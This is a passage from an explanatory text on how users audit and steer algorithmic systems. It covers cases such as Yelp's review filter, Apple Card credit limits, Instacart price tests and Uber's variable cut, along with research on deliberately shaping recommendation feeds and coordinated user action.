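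The owners' main evidence was timing, which can mislead when a company makes many sales calls. Suppose 10,000 businesses turn down advertising in a year, and in any two weeks 5% of businesses lose a good review to the filter, whether they advertise or not. About 500 owners would then lose a good review within two weeks of saying no. Only those 500 would have anything to report, and their stories would be true and alarming even though refusing had no effect on the filter. Checking the suspicion requires comparing businesses that refused with those that bought advertising or never got a call.

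Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research that found no significant difference between advertisers and non-advertisers in the ratings of their filtered reviews. This is good evidence that there was no general policy of hiding non-advertisers' praise, but weaker evidence about what happened to particular businesses after particular calls.

The filter could also have hurt non-advertisers without using advertising as a factor. Eslami and colleagues read 458 forum posts in which 242 Yelp users discussed the filter between 2010 and 2017. The most common theory was that it removes reviews by people who are hardly active on Yelp, such as those who have written few reviews or have no friends on the site. One owner with few customers had struggled to get three reviews, and the filter removed all three. If such a rule exists and affects small businesses most, and those businesses are also less likely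 to buy advertising, non-advertisers will lose more of their reviews, just as they would if Yelp were punishing them.

People's opinions of Yelp's review filter tended to match their interests. Yelp rarely filters reviews by its "elite" members and invites them to parties with free food, and these members mostly defended the filter. Business owners were more likely to question it.

### The Apple Card couples

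Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card, in August 2019. On 7 November, the technology entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property in common. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his own limit was ten times his wife's. "We have no separate bank or credit card accounts or any separate assets," he wrote, in a post quoted by PaymentsJournal.

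Apple Card's rules helped reveal the difference between spouses' credit limits. Couples often share a credit card by making one spouse an authorised user of the other's account, which gives them a single limit. Apple Card didn't allow authorised users, so spouses who both wanted the card had to apply separately and could compare the limits they received.

Goldman Sachs reviewed both couples' files and within days raised the women's limits to match their husbands'. The New York State Department of Financial Services opened an investigation, which it describes in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). The law forbids lenders to consider an applicant's sex. It recognises both disparate treatment, which is deliberately using a protected trait such as sex in a decision, and disparate impact, which is applying a policy that looks neutral but produces unequal results for a protected group.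 Lenders may still offer different terms to people who differ in creditworthiness.

The regulator interviewed people who had complained, read several thousand pages of records and analysed the applications of nearly 400,000 New Yorkers. It used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and the regulator found no evidence of either kind of unlawful discrimination.

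Goldman Sachs could also explain its decision about each person who had complained to the regulator by pointing to factors such as credit score, debt, income or missed payments. Couples who shared their money still had separate credit histories. Sometimes only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. Lenders treat experience with several kinds of debt as a sign that someone will repay new debt, so a bank can assess two people living off the same account very differently.

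Hansson's and Wozniak's posts could therefore be accurate without showing how the bank treated women in general. Suppose 10,000 couples apply, and in 400 of them one spouse gets at least ten times the other's limit. If chance and credit histories give the wife the lower limit in half of these couples, 200 wives will have a shocking comparison to report. So will 200 husbands, but they are less likely to suspect sexism and join a discussion about it. Readers of the discussion would see many women with low limits and hardly any men.

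Comparing people with similar credit histories can also miss a gap between groups. Suppose a bank offers $12,000 to everyone with a long credit history and $4,000 to everyone with a short one, and 60% of men but only 40% of women have a long one. Men and women with the same history get the same limit, but the average is $8,800 for men and $7,200 for women. If women have shorter histories because couples tend to put the mortgage in the husband's name, that inequality also lowers women's average credit limit.

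The New York State Department of Financial Services found that Apple Card's bank broke no law, but acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate inequality. It did not publish the average credit limits for men and women, so readers of its report can't tell whether they differed. Someone could accept the legal finding and still think the system unfair.

The regulator criticised the companies for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. An agent could not tell Hansson why the two limits differed, and new cardholders had to wait six months before they could appeal. US law requires lenders to explain a refusal but not a low limit. Goldman Sachs explained its decisions when the regulator asked, so it could presumably have told its customers more. It dropped the six-month wait soon after the posts, and Apple's website later described the data used in the decisions.

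Almost everyone who complained to the regulator did so because past experience with credit had led them to expect a better offer. Most already had good access to credit, so their complaints reveal little about how credit scoring treats people whom lenders have refused for years.

### From Amazon's DVDs to Instacart's eggs

Online shoppers usually have to compare prices with strangers to find out whether they are being charged differently. In September 2000, members of a forum for DVD fans discovered that Amazon was charging them different prices for the same discs. The Washington Post reported that one man had bought a film for $24.49 and found it a week later at $26.24. He deleted the cookies that identified him as a regular customer, and the price fell to $22.74. Many people concluded that Amazon was charging its loyal customers more. Amazon said it had varied the discounts at random, and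 it refunded customers who had paid the higher prices.

The man's experiment could not settle the argument, because Amazon's software might have been giving each new visitor a random price. Deleting his cookies would then have given him another random price. If there were three equally likely prices, someone who first saw the highest would see a lower one two times out of three after deleting their cookies.

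A much larger comparison came 25 years later. The grocery-delivery company Instacart had bought the pricing-software firm Eversight in 2022 and was promoting its price-testing tools. The company told retailers on its website that shoppers would not know they were in an experiment, and that each shopper would see small changes on only a few products. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) describes how the think tank worked with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union to find those changes by having many people shop at once.

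Volunteers took part in five tests of Instacart prices in September 2025, covering three Safeway and two Target stores in Seattle, Washington, Saint Paul and North Canton, Ohio. They met by video call for four tests and in a conference room for the fifth. In each test, everyone chose the same store, put the same 18 to 20 products in their cart at the same time and sent in screenshots of the prices, without having to buy anything.

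The researchers received data from 437 people but could use only 193 of the submissions. The others were incomplete or contained mistakes, such as the wrong size of cereal box or the wrong store. This is why some reports say that 437 people took part and others say about 200.

Of the products tested, 74% had more than one price. For those products, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. The basket total varied by about 7% on average.

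| Product | Store | Prices at the same time | Gap between lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dozen eggs | Safeway, Washington | $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69, $4.79 | 20% |
| Corn flakes | Safeway, Washington | $2.99, $3.49, $3.69 | 23% |
| Ten energy bars | Safeway, Seattle | $19.43, $19.99, $21.99 | 13% |
| Whole basket | Safeway, Seattle | $114.34, $119.85, $123.93 | 8% |
| Whole basket | Target, North Canton | $84.43, $84.81, $84.92, $87.91, $90.47 | 7% |

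Instacart replied that it assigned customers to the price tests at random, by product category and location, and that the tests used no personal or demographic data. It said that only ten retailers ran such tests and that most customers saw the standard price, but that food brands may use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide on discounts. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then explained that it collected Target's published prices, added a charge to cover its own costs and had been testing how large that charge should be.

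The results fit the claim of random assignment. Shoppers fell into groups whose members saw identical prices for every product. In Saint Paul, for example, nearly everyone belonged to one of seven groups. The researchers found no significant link between the prices people saw and their age, race, gender, income or previous use of Instacart. However, 193 people spread over five tests are too few to rule out a modest link.

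Some shoppers also saw different discounts on an item that cost everyone the same. A bottle of ketchup was $4.99 for every tester at one Safeway, but the crossed-out "original" price beside it ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. A shopper who compared only the final prices would have missed the difference.

### What the price tests cost

The most widely quoted figure from the study is that Instacart's price tests could cost a family $1,200 a year. Groundwork Collaborative started from Instacart's estimate that a household of four spends $363 per person per month on groceries:

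$363 × 4 people × 12 months = $17,424 a year

7% of $17,424 ≈ $1,220

For a family that buys all its groceries through Instacart, this is the difference between always getting the lowest total and always getting the highest. If a family is put in different groups at different times, the cheap and expensive baskets will partly cancel out. Families who rarely use Instacart would lose much less.

The calculation also doesn't show what the family would have paid without any tests. At the Seattle Safeway, a box of Wheat Thins crackers cost $3.99 for 8% of shoppers, $4.31 for another 8%, $4.69 for 22% and $4.89 for 62%. The average was $4.73. If the normal price was $3.99, the test cost the average buyer 74 cents. If it was $4.89, the test saved them 16 cents. The screenshots can't show which price was normal, but Instacart says most customers see the standard price, which would suggest it was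 $4.89, at least for these crackers.

Many shoppers objected to the tests regardless of who gained from them. The partners published their findings on 9 December 2025. On 17 December, Reuters reported that the FTC had opened an investigation, and on 22 December Instacart announced that it would immediately stop retailers' price tests, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Instacart said the tests had "missed the mark for some customers". It continues to let stores and brands test different promotions and discounts, so two shoppers could still pay different amounts for the same item. In January 2026, New York's attorney general asked the company for more information and questioned whether it was complying with the state's price disclosure law.

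### How many people need to compare

Price tests are hard to discover in ordinary life because a small group of friends may all see the same price. Suppose software randomly shows a higher price to one shopper in five. Two shoppers see different prices if the first gets the high price and the second the low one, or the other way round:

P(two shoppers differ) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%

Two friends who compare one product will therefore see the same price 68% of the time, and may wrongly conclude that everybody does. In a group of *n* shoppers, the test stays hidden only if all of them get the low price or all get the high one:

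P(at least two prices appear) = 1 − 0.8ⁿ − 0.2ⁿ

| Shoppers who compare | Chance that they see more than one price |
|---|---|
| 2 | 32% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 99% |

Two friends can also improve their chances of finding a price difference by comparing more products. If the software draws a separate random price for each product, they will find at least one difference among five products 85% of the time. This works less well when the software puts each shopper into a group with a fixed set of prices, because two people in the same group will see the same price for every product.

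Shoppers need to look at the same moment, as the Instacart volunteers did. Otherwise the price may have changed for everyone in between.

Detecting bias in prices takes many more people than discovering that prices differ. If 20% of men and 30% of women see the higher price, ten shoppers would probably discover that prices differ, but detecting the gap between the groups by the usual statistical standard would take about 290 men and 290 women. That is three times as many people as Groundwork Collaborative and its partners could include in their analysis.

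### What Uber keeps

Uber drivers in Britain used to know the company's cut because it was a fixed share of the fare, first 20% and later 25%, and passengers were charged by time and distance. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and had extended it across the country by that summer. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary independently, so Uber's share can change with every trip. Drivers' weekly reports also stopped showing the fares. Some drivers asked their passengers instead, which Uber later banned. One driver learned this way that a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32.

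*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) draws on the pooled records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The drivers got these records by using their legal right to a copy of their data, with help from the nonprofit Worker Info Exchange. Unlike the app, the files showed passengers' fares, but they had no trip numbers, so the researchers had to match fares to payments by time.

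Uber had said that its cut was stable, and its mean cut had stayed at 25%, but the median had risen from 25% to 29%. On some trips, Uber kept more than half of the fare. The mean and median can differ because Uber sometimes pays a driver more than the passenger pays, and these losses pull down the mean. For example, if Uber's cuts of five fares are −10%, 28%, 29%, 37% and 41%, the mean is 25% and the median is 29%.

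Uber also took a larger percentage of higher fares, so averaging the percentages from each trip understates its share of total fares. Suppose it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. The average is 25%, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50, which is 34%. Binns and colleagues calculate that what Uber kept per hour of work, after paying the driver, rose by 38%, from £8.47 before February 2022 to £11.70 after the change. Inflation may explain part of the increase.

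Hourly pay depends heavily on which hours count as work. Between 2020 and 2024 the drivers averaged £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition, which covers only driving to a passenger and carrying them. They averaged £15.98 if waiting for a job also counts, as a British employment tribunal had ruled it should. Both figures are before fuel, insurance and repairs. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

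The researchers had records for 114 drivers covering the year before and the year after dynamic pricing began. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07, with 93 earning less and 21 earning more. Any of the 93 could have blamed the loss on bad luck or a poor choice of hours, but pooling the records showed that the loss was common, at least in this group.

These drivers may have done worse than the rest of Britain's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers. They had joined a scheme for people who wanted to examine their data, and all the files date from October 2023 or later, when drivers who had lost income had more reason to sign up. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may have changed over the same period, and Binns and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay. Their evidence that Uber's cut now varies from trip to trip is stronger, because it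 comes from the company's own records of fares and payments.

They also argue that pay became so unpredictable that drivers' experience lost much of its value. To test this, they trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 variables, such as distance and time of day. A model trained on 2021 trips explained 84% of the variation in 2022 pay, but one trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay far worse than guessing the average. Their other results make the argument less convincing. A model trained on 2017 trips still explained 79% of the variation in 2023, and one trained on 2019 trips explained 83% in 2024. If the old patterns had disappeared, those models should have predicted poorly too. The 2022 records may have been unusual, especially since Uber changed how it recorded fares that February.

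American drivers have pooled their records as well. Calacci, Rao and colleagues' *FairFare* (2025) collected data on 76,625 rides by 45 drivers between 2017 and 2024. Customers paid an average of $24.71 per ride, and $13.60 of that, or 55%, went to the driver as base pay. Uber may not have kept all the rest, since the records list fees separately. Its pricing also changed during those years.

In December 2024, Uber began showing British drivers its average cut for each week, though still not for each trip. Uber's figure can be lower than the researchers' because the company deducts passenger discounts and charges such as London's congestion fee from its share. Drivers can use the weekly average to check whether Uber's overall cut is rising, but not to identify the trips on which it took half the fare.

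## How individuals steer feeds and scores

Users can change the information a system receives about them to try to get a better result than ordinary use would give. They can do this even when they can't change the system itself, as with drivers who find out how Uber splits their fares or people whose feeds fill up with posts they hate.

People change different things depending on the system. Users of a feed change the behaviour it learns from, for instance by liking, skipping or searching to influence what appears later. People who post change the words that software scans. Borrowers, job applicants and gig workers change the profile that a scoring system grades.

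### Liking and skipping on purpose

For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), Li, Kuo and colleagues interviewed 34 people between December 2022 and April 2023 about how they influence their feeds. Most were aged 18 to 25 and used Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, or Xiaohongshu, a photo and video app known in English as RedNote. Only one used TikTok.

Engineers usually divide feedback into explicit feedback, such as pressing a "not interested" button, and implicit feedback, which the system infers from ordinary use. Li and colleagues add *intentional implicit feedback*, meaning ordinary actions that people take because they expect the system to infer something from them. The table shows the most common explicit and intentional implicit tactics.

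| Tactic | Participants (of 34) | What they hoped for |
|---|---|---|
| Marking a post "not interested" | 21 | Fewer posts like it |
| Ignoring a post or swiping past it | 20 | Fewer posts like it, but less drastically |
| Searching for something new | 19 | More posts on that topic, or a more varied feed |
| Deliberately clicking a post or its comments | 14 | More posts like it |
| Leaving the app for a while or switching to another | 12 | A feed that "cools down" |
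| Lingering on a post | 4 | More posts like it |

Only two participants used likes this way. Three had switched off personalisation altogether, but all three switched it back on because the feed had become dull.

Some people swiped past posts instead of pressing "not interested" out of concern for other users. One participant thought that if many people pressed the button on a post, it might not reach those who needed it. Such concern may be fairly common. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, and 32 said they had deliberately engaged with or avoided posts to influence other people's feeds.

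Participants reported mixed results. One searched for exam centres and got posts about good-luck rituals, which made her anxious. Another had searched for the anime series *Haikyuu!!* so often that her feed kept showing it after she moved on and searched for a different series. A third watched a couple of videos about OpenAI, after which AI content filled his feed, and he stayed off the app until there was less of it. The AI content might have decreased even if he had kept using the app, which interviews can't rule out.

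Keeping a separate account stops one set of clicks from entering the other account's history, provided the company doesn't link the two. People described this and other tactics in a survey reported in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024). One had several YouTube accounts so that a friend's links would not affect their recommendations. Others opened a private browser window to look something up once, or left a playlist running for a day or two to push their recommendations towards a genre. One person clicked "like" on videos they disliked and "dislike" on videos they liked, and sometimes left the room while a video was playing, to be "purposefully unpredictable".

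### Words that filters might miss

People who post can also change what a system reads. *Algospeak* means altering or replacing words to get past automatic moderation, such as writing "unalive" for "kill" or "seggs" for "sex". Its users believe that software removes or demotes posts containing forbidden words. Li and colleagues mention two related habits. "Voldemorting" is leaving out a name so that the post doesn't turn up in connection with it, and "screenshotting" is sharing a picture of a page to show it to readers without sending it traffic.

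Whether algospeak works depends on the filter. A blocklist containing "kill" won't catch "unalive" until a moderator adds it. A language model processes a word together with the sentences around it, so a substitute that human readers understand at once is unlikely to get past it for long. Algospeak can also hide a post from people who search for the ordinary word.

A creator's own experience is poor evidence of whether a coded word evades a filter. Suppose a filter hides one in ten posts that use the plain word. A creator who switches to the coded word and publishes five posts without trouble may conclude that the code works, but five posts with the plain word would all have got through 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A fair test would randomly assign the plain or coded word to many similar posts.

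Some women on LinkedIn changed the tone of their posts by using "male coded" language. This tactic is based on the same idea, and its effect is just as hard to judge from a handful of posts.

### Credit files, CVs and ratings

Borrowers have better information than creators do, because credit-scoring companies publish part of their method. FICO, whose scores most American lenders use, says the amounts people owe make up about 30% of a typical score. That portion depends partly on how much of their credit limit they are using. Suppose someone with a $2,000 limit spends $1,000 a month on a card and always pays the bill in full. If the bank reports the balance on the day it issues the bill, the credit file shows 50% of the limit in use. If the borrower pays $800 a few days before that day, it shows 10%.

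A well-timed payment can raise a borrower's credit score even though they spend and repay the same amount and are no more reliable at repaying. This is a mild form of gaming that personal finance guides openly recommend. FICO's newer 10T score also uses changes in balances over the previous two years, which makes a single well-timed payment less useful.

Job applicants have to guess more about how they are scored. Many believe software rejects any CV that lacks the right keywords, so they copy phrases from the job advertisement, and some add invisible keywords in white text. Recruiting software does let employers search and rank CVs by their wording, but employers set it up in different ways, and an applicant who gets no reply can't tell whether a program or a person turned them down. Hidden text is risky because software that extracts a CV's plain text will show it to the recruiter.

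Better wording helps jobseekers with human readers. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment with nearly half a million people on an online job market. Those randomly offered software that corrected their writing were 8% more likely to get hired. Employers made the hiring decisions, so the result doesn't show that the same changes would get a CV past an automated filter.

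Gig workers can raise their ratings by choosing whom they serve. Suppose a driver's score is the average of the last 100 ratings, and 96 passengers gave five stars while 4 gave one, for an average of 4.84. If the driver had avoided two of the four unhappy passengers, perhaps by refusing late-night pickups outside bars, and had carried two five-star passengers instead, the average would be 4.92 even if the driving stayed the same. But apps usually hide who gave which rating, so the driver has to guess which passengers to avoid.

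Drivers also choose rides based on pay. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), Cen, Ilyas and Mądry note that an Uber driver who learns that the algorithm doesn't penalise frequent cancellations may cancel low-paying rides they would normally accept. If Uber's software learns drivers' preferences from the rides they accept, it will then underestimate this driver's willingness to take such rides. Similarly, a recommender that learns from clicks will underestimate someone's interest in a video they would enjoy but refuse to click on.

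### Clicks as moves in a game

Cen and colleagues distinguish naive users, who do whatever they enjoy most now, from strategic users, who also consider what the system will learn from their behavior. Their model is a repeated game between a platform and a user who knows the platform's rule. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) simplifies the game to two steps. In the first, called the *cold start*, the system shows a new user a variety of content and records what they consume. In the second, it recommends content based on that record.

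In one example, Cen and colleagues describe a film service that recognises only three types of viewer: those who click only horror films, those who click only comedies and those who click both. The service earns one point per click. A viewer gains a point by clicking a film they like and loses one by clicking a film they don't.

Suppose a viewer likes 80% of the horror films and 30% of the comedies. The service starts by showing her ten of each. If she clicks everything she likes, it classifies her as someone who watches both, because a horror-only viewer would never have clicked a comedy. It then recommends horror and comedy equally. If she ignores even the comedies she likes, it recommends only horror. (The full model adds a few random recommendations, which this example leaves out.)

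| | She clicks every film she likes | She clicks only the horror films she likes |
|---|---|---|
| Points from the first 20 films | 8 + 3 = 11 | 8 |
| Next 100 recommendations | 50 horror, 50 comedy | 100 horror |
| Points from those 100 films | 40 + 15 = 55 | 80 |
| Total | 66 | 88 |

She gives up three comedies and ends up 22 points ahead. The service also gains, getting 88 clicks instead of 66. Cen and colleagues prove that in this setting, strategic users never leave the platform worse off as long as it keeps the same algorithm.

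Such steering becomes a problem when the platform wants to change its algorithm. Suppose the service considers demoting violent films, so that half of everyone's recommendations will be comedies whatever they click. Nothing in its records suggests that this viewer likes comedies, so it predicts that she will click none of the 50 comedies it would show her. But under the new rule she no longer gains anything by ignoring comedies, so she will click the 15 she likes. Her old clicks accurately reflected what she wanted the service to do, but they didn't show which films she enjoyed.

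Cen and colleagues show that a more detailed set of user types, which should improve recommendations, can reduce the platform's payoff when users are strategic.

Haupt and colleagues find that strategic use burdens people with unusual tastes the most. Suppose nearly everyone enjoys football clips and a small group also loves knitting videos. If a knitter watches football, the system may classify her as a typical football fan and stop showing her knitting. She therefore has a reason to skip football clips she would have enjoyed and to sit through knitting videos that bore her. A football fan who doesn't care for knitting can watch what he likes. The minority in this model is defined by its less common tastes and may or may not be a group that faces discrimination. The burden is unequal even though the system in the model is designed to pursue the same goals as its users.

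They suggest that a platform could tell users it won't infer their tastes from clips that everyone likes, or provide an automatic private mode for such clips. It could also recommend more minority content, or show new users videos that reveal more about their tastes.

Both models assume that the user knows how the system works, which few people do. Haupt and colleagues also surveyed TikTok users on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, and nearly 60% said they actively shaped their feeds. Some pressed "like" on animal videos to get away from darker material, or watched a boring video to the end because it belonged to a category they wanted to see more of. The survey doesn't show that these tactics work.

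### What listeners did when told what counts

Cen and colleagues tested whether people change their behaviour when they learn how a recommender works. They recruited 750 people online and analysed the results of 657. Each person used a music player for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose songs at random, so listeners' actions could not affect what they heard next, and only the instructions differed.

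At the start, the researchers told half the listeners that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was meant to learn about the general public's taste in music. Before the second session, the researchers told one randomly chosen group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they listened. A third group got no such information.

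Listeners who were told that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those told that listening time mattered. The uninformed group fell in between. People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped 3 more within five seconds. People who thought listening time mattered seemed to divide it more unevenly between songs, as they would if they were dwelling on favourites and cutting other songs short, but this could have been due to chance.

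Participants in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain their results, because the promise of recommendations also increased clicks on controls, such as pause, that the instructions never mentioned. But listeners who expected recommendations did not respond measurably more to the information about likes and listening time, as they should have if they were trying to improve those recommendations. The researchers suggest that people assume likes matter most whatever they are told. The response to the promise of recommendations is therefore better evidence that listeners plan ahead than the response to the instructions, which some may have simply followed.

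Age had little effect on whether people adapted, but it affected how they adapted. When they expected recommendations, listeners under 35 mainly skipped more songs, while those over 35 clicked more.

In answers to an open question, about 47% described doing something similar in daily life. This figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it put in this category varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

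One listener who wanted more punk gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated by the band Blink-182. A company could misread many such clicks. If a new algorithm gets more likes than the old one, the company will probably conclude that users prefer it, but users may be clicking more to correct worse recommendations.

### Whether the feed responds

Strategic clicks are useful only if the system reacts as the user expects. When Masood and colleagues tested TikTok, its feed showed no immediate response to likes or shares. They did not test skipping or searching, which were far more popular than likes among the people Li and colleagues interviewed.

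Masood and colleagues also found that the topics people watch most change quickly, which could make users overestimate their influence over the feed. They sorted videos into 100 groups by content and identified the groups each person spent the most time watching. On an average day, five groups took up half of a person's viewing time, but about four of those five were different the next day. Someone who starts skipping cooking videos may well find other topics dominating the feed the next day and credit the skipping. Skipping may cause some of this turnover, since the measure depends on what people chose to watch, but one day's change is weak evidence that skipping works.

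X provides the clearest evidence that a user's behaviour can steer a feed in a direction the user doesn't want. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American X users and found that the users' algorithmic feeds favoured posts that clashed with their values. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), participants installed a browser extension in September and October 2024 that recorded their feeds, and answered a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tolerance, dominance and hedonism. Posts from accounts they had chosen to follow did match their values.

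Replies seem to be the main reason. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but they often replied to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet they seemed to influence the feed more than likes, which were much more common. The pattern was stronger for Democrats, who objected more to the posts they replied to. In Fast Company Middle East, the researchers describe the posts that the algorithm amplified as over four times more misaligned for Democrats.

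The study was observational, so it can't prove that replying to infuriating posts brings more of them. People whose feeds are already full of such posts have more chances to reply to them. However, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed much of the explanation in a response that 404 Media quotes. He wrote that X's prediction of replies had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", and that the company had known that angry replies brought more of it.

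Bier added that X had since multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for friends' posts, which he said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The earlier example of a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's provocation shows how this could work. With weights of 1, 10 and −5, the provocation scored 0.50 and the photo 0.25. Multiplying the photo's reply term by 15 raises its score to 0.20 + 1.50 − 0.05 = 1.65, well above the provocation's. X made this change for everybody, whereas individual users could only attempt something similar by resisting the urge to argue.

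People can engage with posts they don't enjoy. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed and found that the ranking amplified emotional posts hostile to the other side, which users said made them feel worse. Someone trying to steer a feed like this would be sensible not to reply to posts they hate, even though a reply is the most natural way to express disapproval.

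### Buttons that say "not interested"

A button for rejecting posts ought to remove the need for such self-control. In 2022, the Mozilla Foundation published an experiment with YouTube's buttons, *Does This Button Work?*, by Ricks and McCrosky. More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. Depending on the volunteer's group, pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or none at all. The researchers then counted how often YouTube went on to recommend videos similar to the rejected ones. Compared with sending nothing, the four kinds prevented the following shares of unwanted recommendations:

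| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Removing the video from the watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

On YouTube in 2022, someone who would otherwise have seen 100 unwanted videos would still have seen about 89 after using "not interested". That figure may not apply today, but Xiaohongshu and Douyin users have made similar complaints. One told Li and colleagues that after she pressed the button, closely related posts stopped but somewhat related ones continued, and she came to believe she had to keep pressing it.

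The button's ambiguity is part of the problem. Someone who rejects a video of a presenter shouting about football might be tired of football, the shouting or the presenter, and the system gets the same signal in all three cases. "Don't recommend channel" is clearer, which may be why it worked best.

In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018) gave people feeds with settings that either worked or had random effects. People were more satisfied when they had settings, even when the settings didn't work. When the feed didn't do what they expected, they often blamed themselves. This is understandable, because users can't see the feed they would have had without the setting. So a company can't show that a control works by reporting that users like it.

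### Workarounds become settings

Platforms have begun to let people state preferences they used to signal with clicks. Instagram's "Your Algorithm", which began with short videos in December 2025, shows users the topics that Instagram has inferred from their behaviour and lets them ask for more or less of each. In principle, someone who wants more punk no longer has to press "like" on a song they hate to get it. But if a user asks for less politics and keeps replying to political posts, the result depends on how much weight the system gives to the request and to the replies.

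To find out whether the setting works, someone would have to repeat Mozilla's experiment on Instagram. All volunteers would choose topics to avoid. The researchers would submit only a random half of these requests to Instagram and count the unwanted posts in both groups over several weeks.

Experimental tools offer some evidence that people can improve their feeds by stating their preferences, though they often don't know in advance what they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes a language model that interviews users about their preferences and asks about borderline cases they hadn't considered. Of the participants, 48% preferred the feed from the interview, 29% preferred the alternative and 23% were neutral. A cut-down version of the tool brought no significant improvement, which suggests that the benefit was more than a placebo effect. The interview helped most when people's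 first instructions had left out their more specific or unusual preferences.

*Compass* (2026) tested a tool that lets people keep adjusting lists of what they want to see more of and what to avoid. In a field study, its users' feeds contained significantly more of the content they had asked for than the feeds of people using a comparison tool, and they spent a larger share of their viewing time on that content. The comparison feeds caught up somewhat during the study, so part of the tool's advantage may be that it improves feeds sooner.

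Other researchers have let people choose values instead of topics. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments with 141 and 250 participants, who set a weight for each value. The resulting feeds reflected their choices and differed substantially from engagement-driven feeds. Epstein's team has built a browser extension that reorders feeds by the user's own values. In Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), Epstein warns that the extension could leave people with feeds that do little more than echo their tastes, which is what the Douyin and Xiaohongshu users who searched for unfamiliar topics were trying to escape.

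## How groups of users act together on an algorithm

Someone who skips football videos mainly changes their own feed. The system's recommendations to other people depend on patterns learned from everyone's data, and one user supplies almost none of it. If ten million people each contribute a hundred clicks, a user who clicks a thousand times as much as anyone else provides only about one click in 10,000.

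Separate efforts also tend to cancel out. If a thousand fans each promote a different singer, no singer gains much, but if they all promote the same one, the system receives a thousand examples of one pattern. Fans who work together can also pool what they know to work out which pattern to produce. Researchers call it algorithmic collective action when many users coordinate their behaviour or data to change what a learning system does.

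Groups of users acted together on algorithms before researchers had a theory of it. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) lists 30 cases from forums, newspapers and earlier research. One band earned money by asking fans to stream silent 31-second songs. Some Amazon delivery drivers hung phones in trees and synced them with their own, because the app offered jobs by location. *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) gathers 96 cases of people responding to harm from algorithms, but does not try to rate how well each response worked. Nobody has measured this for most campaigns.

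### Boosting posts

Some TikTok users believe that the platform suppresses marginalised people's posts, and they deliberately interact with those posts in the hope that the algorithm will show them to more people. Fedorova and colleagues cite a May 2020 campaign in solidarity with Black creators, and another in which book fans organised to interact more with content by marginalised authors.

Good evidence shows that these campaigns took place, but much less shows that they changed what the algorithm recommended. Campaigns attract publicity, so a creator's new viewers may have heard about the protest rather than found the creator through the feed. Organisers could separate the two effects by listing creators who need help, quietly boosting a random half and comparing the reach of the two groups.

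Engagement pods, groups of Instagram influencers who agree to like and comment on one another's posts, use the same method for their own benefit. Suppose a post normally gets 50 likes from 1,000 viewers, and 20 pod members then view it and like it. Its rate of likes rises from 5% to 6.9%, which would help in a feed that ranks by overall popularity. In a feed that predicts each viewer's response separately, the extra likes might show only that these 20 people like each other's posts. Sigg and colleagues include pods in their list based on O'Meara's 2019 research on influencers, which establishes that pods exist. Finding out what pods achieve would require comparing similar posts with and without a pod's help.

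### Declining cheap deliveries

DoorDash, the largest food-delivery service in the United States, pays drivers per order, and drivers cover their own fuel and repairs. Sigg and colleagues cite a report in which the workers' organisation Working Washington found that drivers lost money on nearly a third of orders after basic expenses.

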